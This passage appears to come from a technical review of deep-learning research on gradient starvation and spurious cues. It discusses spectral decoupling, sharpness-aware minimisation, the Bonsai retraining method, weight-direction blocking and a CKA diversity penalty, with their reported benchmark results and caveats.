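After pretraining on masked images, the cosine distance between channels stayed high throughout the network, whereas the original ConvNeXt's features had collapsed. Accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning rose from 83.7% to 84.6% for the Base model and from 84.4% to 85.6% for the Large model. Training on labels alone gave smaller gains, from 83.8% to 84.3% for Base and from 84.3% to 84.5% for Large.

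Multiplying a whole grid by one positive number does not change its cosine with any other grid. Apart from the effect of $\beta$, the layer therefore cannot diversify the channels directly, and the change must have come from training. Woo and colleagues measured diversity in the pretrained version but not in the one trained only on labels, so the supervised gain may have another source. Reweighting itself may account for much of the benefit, since two older kinds of layer that also reweight channels or image regions reached 84.4% and 84.5% after masked pretraining, though with 20 million more parameters.

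### Penalising confident scores

Gradient starvation sets in because examples with large margins stop contributing to the gradient. *Spectral decoupling*, the remedy that *Gradient Starvation* proposes, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared scores. When labels are 1 and −1, the squared score of an example equals its squared margin, so the loss becomes

$$\sum_i\left[\log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}m_i^2\right].$$

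Setting the derivative for one example to zero gives

$$\sigma(-m)=\lambda m .$$

The left side falls as $m$ grows and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution, $m^*$, and it is the same for every example. With $\lambda=0.01$, it is about 3.4. A wide enough linearised network can give each training example any score, so all the margins settle at $m^*$. Its response to tangent direction $j$ is then

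$$z_j^*=m^*\sum_i U_{ij}.$$

The formula no longer contains the strengths $s_j$, so making one direction stronger no longer reduces the response to another. By the paper's definition, this means there is no starvation.

However, the penalty fixes the size of the margin but not which cue supplies it. In the earlier example with cues of strength 3 and 1, both cues appear in every input, and the new loss still depends only on their combined margin, so the two cues grow along the same path as before but stop sooner. In the two-layer version with starting products of 0.001, the weak cue supplies about 0.01 of the final margin of 3.4. Yunis notes more generally that spectral decoupling needs data in which no single simple cue predicts the label perfectly.

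The coloured digits meet this condition, because colour is wrong in 10% or 20% of the training images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with standard training to 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. To find out why, Pezeshki and colleagues tested the networks on blank images that had only the misleading colour. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow colour, but only the standard network was completely certain of its answers. When the images also contained digits, shape could override colour in the network trained with spectral decoupling, which scored 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the standard network.

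This is better evidence than an accuracy figure alone, because it separates learning a cue from being dominated by it. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the settings using the test environment, where colour usually points to the wrong label. The chosen network classified only 70.0% of its training images correctly, while colour alone would have given at least 80%, so anyone who selected settings by accuracy on data like the training data would have rejected it.

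On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO reached 87.8% in the worst group, but it works only when the misleading cue is known. The CelebA experiment used a different penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\hat y-\gamma)^2$, which pulls the score towards a target $\gamma$. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ separately for each class, giving four settings in total. Separate targets can make a network more likely to predict "blond", which alone would improve accuracy on blond men, the rarest group. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA by retraining only the final layer, so the improvement does not require new features.

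Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the benefit of the simple penalty. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, applied it to coloured digits from random starting weights and got 49.8% accuracy, the same as guessing. Applying it after some standard training raised this to 65.5%, but they used the test set to choose the length of that training. When they started from a network that had learned only digit shape, further training with the penalty moved it away from that solution.

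In *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), the simple penalty did not help on images with an artificial dominant cue. The version with targets beat weight decay by 8.5 percentage points, but only after extensive tuning on the test set. Such comparisons also depend on how carefully researchers tune the baseline. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites two studies in which well-tuned standard training was surprisingly robust.

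### Optimisers that balance the cues

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) leaves the loss alone and changes where the optimiser measures its gradient. It first takes a small step uphill, to weights where the loss is higher, then applies the gradient from that point to the original weights:

$$\tilde w=w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(w)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rVert},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\tilde w).$$

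Sharpness-aware minimization was designed to find solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Springer and colleagues showed that it also helps a network learn harder cues.

Suppose an easy cue produces a hidden output of 4 and a hard cue an output of 1, both with outgoing weights of 1, giving a margin of 5. As in the researchers' simplified version, an uphill step of length 0.5 changes only the outgoing weights. It lowers each weight by an amount proportional to its hidden output, to 0.51 for the easy cue and 0.88 for the hard one. The margin falls to 2.9, so the example counts 7.5 times as much in the gradient. The signal passing back to each cue also depends on its outgoing weight, so the hard cue's signal grows 6.6-fold and the easy cue's only 3.9-fold.

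SAM thus gives more weight to examples that the model already classifies well using the easy cue, and shifts their gradient towards the other cue. Springer and colleagues simulated these two effects separately in an artificial task with a linear cue and a spiral one. Each effect helped the model learn the spiral, and together they matched the simplified method. On photographs, the researchers confirmed that SAM weights examples more equally, but they could not measure the shift towards the other cue.

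When Springer and colleagues trained networks on the stacked digits and vehicles, SAM gave a lower probe error for vehicles than the other optimiser. SAM also reduced the error for the harder cue from 20.9% to 15.1% on CelebA. The drop on Waterbirds, from 21.8% to 19.7%, is within the variation between runs. The harder cues are gender in CelebA and background in Waterbirds, which are the cues that usually mislead the classifier. SAM therefore made the misleading cue easier to recover too, and it is still necessary to train a final layer that ignores it.

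Counting the directions in the features would have suggested a loss of diversity instead. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) found that SAM lowered the rank of the features in convolutional networks, vision transformers and other architectures, on four classification datasets. Forcing the features to have low rank by other means did not improve accuracy on new images. The two studies used different networks, so they do not establish that lower rank and better-balanced cues occur together, but they give little reason to treat a higher rank as a sign of better balance.

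The Muon optimiser learns cues more evenly, but whether this helps depends on which cue would otherwise dominate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel that predicted the label. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent learned the digits better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Batch size also matters, because the gradient noise from small batches makes Muon learn strong directions first again, according to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026).

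### Training again without the first cue

If an easy cue starves the others, a second network might learn them once the easy cue no longer suffices. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou built the *Bonsai* method on this idea. The first round is standard training. The researchers then split the training examples into those the first network classified correctly and those it got wrong, and train a new network from scratch to minimise the loss on whichever group it does worst on:

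$$\min_f\;\max_i\;\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

A network that relied on the same cue would again fail on the second group, so the new network has to learn something else. It could memorise the mistakes, so training stops when accuracy on held-out examples falls. Later rounds add the groups formed by each new network.

A final stage combines the features found in each round. One network learns a shared set of features, with a separate linear classifier for each round that is trained to reproduce the predictions of that round's network. The shared features must therefore support the predictions of all the earlier networks, but only one network has to be run.

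On coloured digits, spectral decoupling reached 69.8% accuracy when it started from Bonsai features and 70.4% with those features frozen, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour. A classifier trained in the standard way on the frozen features reached only 35.6%. The features included shape, but colour still predicted the labels in the training data. Adding a cue to the features is therefore not enough when the final layer learns from biased data.

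On the tissue images in Camelyon17, using a standard classifier on frozen features from two rounds raised accuracy at a new hospital from 66.6% to 78.2% and reduced the spread between runs from 9.8 points to 2.6. The networks from those rounds scored 66.6% and 73.2% on their own. In Zhang and Bottou's experiment, joining 20 ordinary networks gave 76.5%. Adding features from a third round lowered the combined accuracy to 72.9%, and that round's network scored 61.8% on its own, so cues found later are not necessarily good ones.

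Bonsai differs from methods that discard the first cue and keep the second. In a variant of the coloured digits in which shape predicted the label better than colour, one such method fell from 70.9% to 51.0%, while standard training on Bonsai features reached 71.7%. But Bonsai needs the first network's mistakes to form the second group, and on the digits stacked with vehicles, that network makes almost none.

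Another option is to remove the misleading cue and leave the rest of the representation alone. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) finds the examples affected by the cue from their tendency to be scattered in feature space, then learns a transformation of the features that cancels the cue. On image and text benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was more than 20% higher than with standard training, so using less of the representation can bring a large improvement.

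Yunis blocks directions in the weights instead. After training a network, Yunis decomposes each weight matrix and saves the three input directions with the largest singular values. The next network starts afresh, but every update removes the component along the saved directions:

$$\nabla W\leftarrow\nabla W\,(I-VV^{\top}),$$

where the columns of $V$ are those directions. Yunis applies the same projection to the weights themselves, because momentum could otherwise reintroduce a blocked direction. Each round adds three more directions to $V$.

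Yunis tested this on the stacked digits and vehicles with a small, fully connected network. In the first rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class gave an error close to 100%, while swapping the vehicle had almost no effect. Over later rounds the pattern reversed, and swapping the vehicle gave errors above 60%. The first-layer weights show the same transition. At first, their two strongest directions are templates for 0 and 1. Increasingly fine details of the digits then replace them, and patterns in the vehicle half appear last.

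This supports one prediction of the starvation account, that a network will learn the harder cue once the easy one is no longer usable, but it does not mean that the network learned both. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but error on new images rose. Yunis attributes the switch to the destruction of the digit signal. Middle-layer probes for the vehicle improved only from 65.1% in early rounds to 69.3% in late ones, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the late networks.

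Two controls did not make the network switch from digits to vehicles. One was the Muon optimizer. The other treated the whole gradient as one long vector and made it perpendicular to earlier directions, which probably failed because almost any two directions in such a large space are already nearly perpendicular.

### Different features, same behaviour

Yunis then repeated the earlier test of transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, this time with blocked directions. Ten networks trained in sequence reached a probe accuracy of 30.4%, barely above the 29.8% of ten networks with different random seeds. The CKA similarity between networks was also about the same in both sets.

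Two networks can have perpendicular weights and still detect the same cue. If two pixels always show the same patch of grass, one network can read the first pixel and another the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but both networks detect grass. Reordering a network's channels in one layer and undoing the reordering in the next also changes the weights without changing the output.

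CKA ignores such rearrangements, so Yunis turned it into a penalty. While training network $i$, Yunis picks an earlier network $j$ at random for each batch and adds the average similarity over $N$ chosen layers to the loss:

$$\mathcal L_i=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\mathrm{CKA}\big(X_l^i,X_l^j\big).$$

Probe accuracy rose by almost six points, to 35.7%. Yunis reports the best result over several choices of layers and penalty strength, but the gain is far larger than the variation between runs, about 0.3 points. This is good evidence that separate training runs leave useful features undiscovered and that a general penalty can recover some of them. Yunis ran no cue-swap tests on these networks, so the result doesn't show which cues were recovered.

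The same penalty did not help language models. When the small transformers trained on simple stories were tested on Simple English Wikipedia, their combined predictions had a loss of 7.68 with different random seeds and 7.69 with the penalty. Yunis tried comparing only the most similar pair of layers, averaging over the words of each passage, treating every word separately and projecting the features onto random directions, but none of these lowered the loss.

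The penalty had worked as intended, since CKA between the networks' features was low. But Yunis also measured the similarity of the gradients reaching those features from the prediction task, and this remained high, whereas it had fallen in the image classifiers. The language models had apparently learned to represent text differently but still adjusted to errors in much the same way. Yunis suspects that next-word prediction uses so much of a model's capacity that little is left for a second solution.

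CKA and effective rank can both indicate more diversity even when the classifier has learned no new cue for the label. For example, one network might have a single feature, grass, with a variance of 1, while another has the same feature plus an unrelated one with a variance of 100, to which the final layer gives no weight. The two networks give identical answers to every picture, but the CKA between them is only 0.01 because the high-variance feature dominates the comparison. If the extra feature had a variance of 1, the second network's effective rank would be 2 instead of 1.

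Yunis next encouraged diversity in the models' outputs, which features that a model ignores cannot affect. Some versions rewarded each language model for disagreeing with an earlier one, and others gave extra weight to words that an earlier model had predicted badly or with little confidence. The resulting losses were between 7.65 and 7.69, no clear improvement over using different random seeds. Giving more weight in the combined prediction to the most confident model, or to the one that differed most from the others, did not help either.

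A model that disagrees with its predecessor may have found another valid cue, or it may just be wrong in a new way. Yunis believes these methods failed because they cannot distinguish the two cases. Yunis suggests looking for structured subsets of the training data that lead to different solutions, though nobody has yet found a general way to identify such subsets. Emphasizing only the hardest examples may not work, because they could lead to much the same solution as the full dataset.
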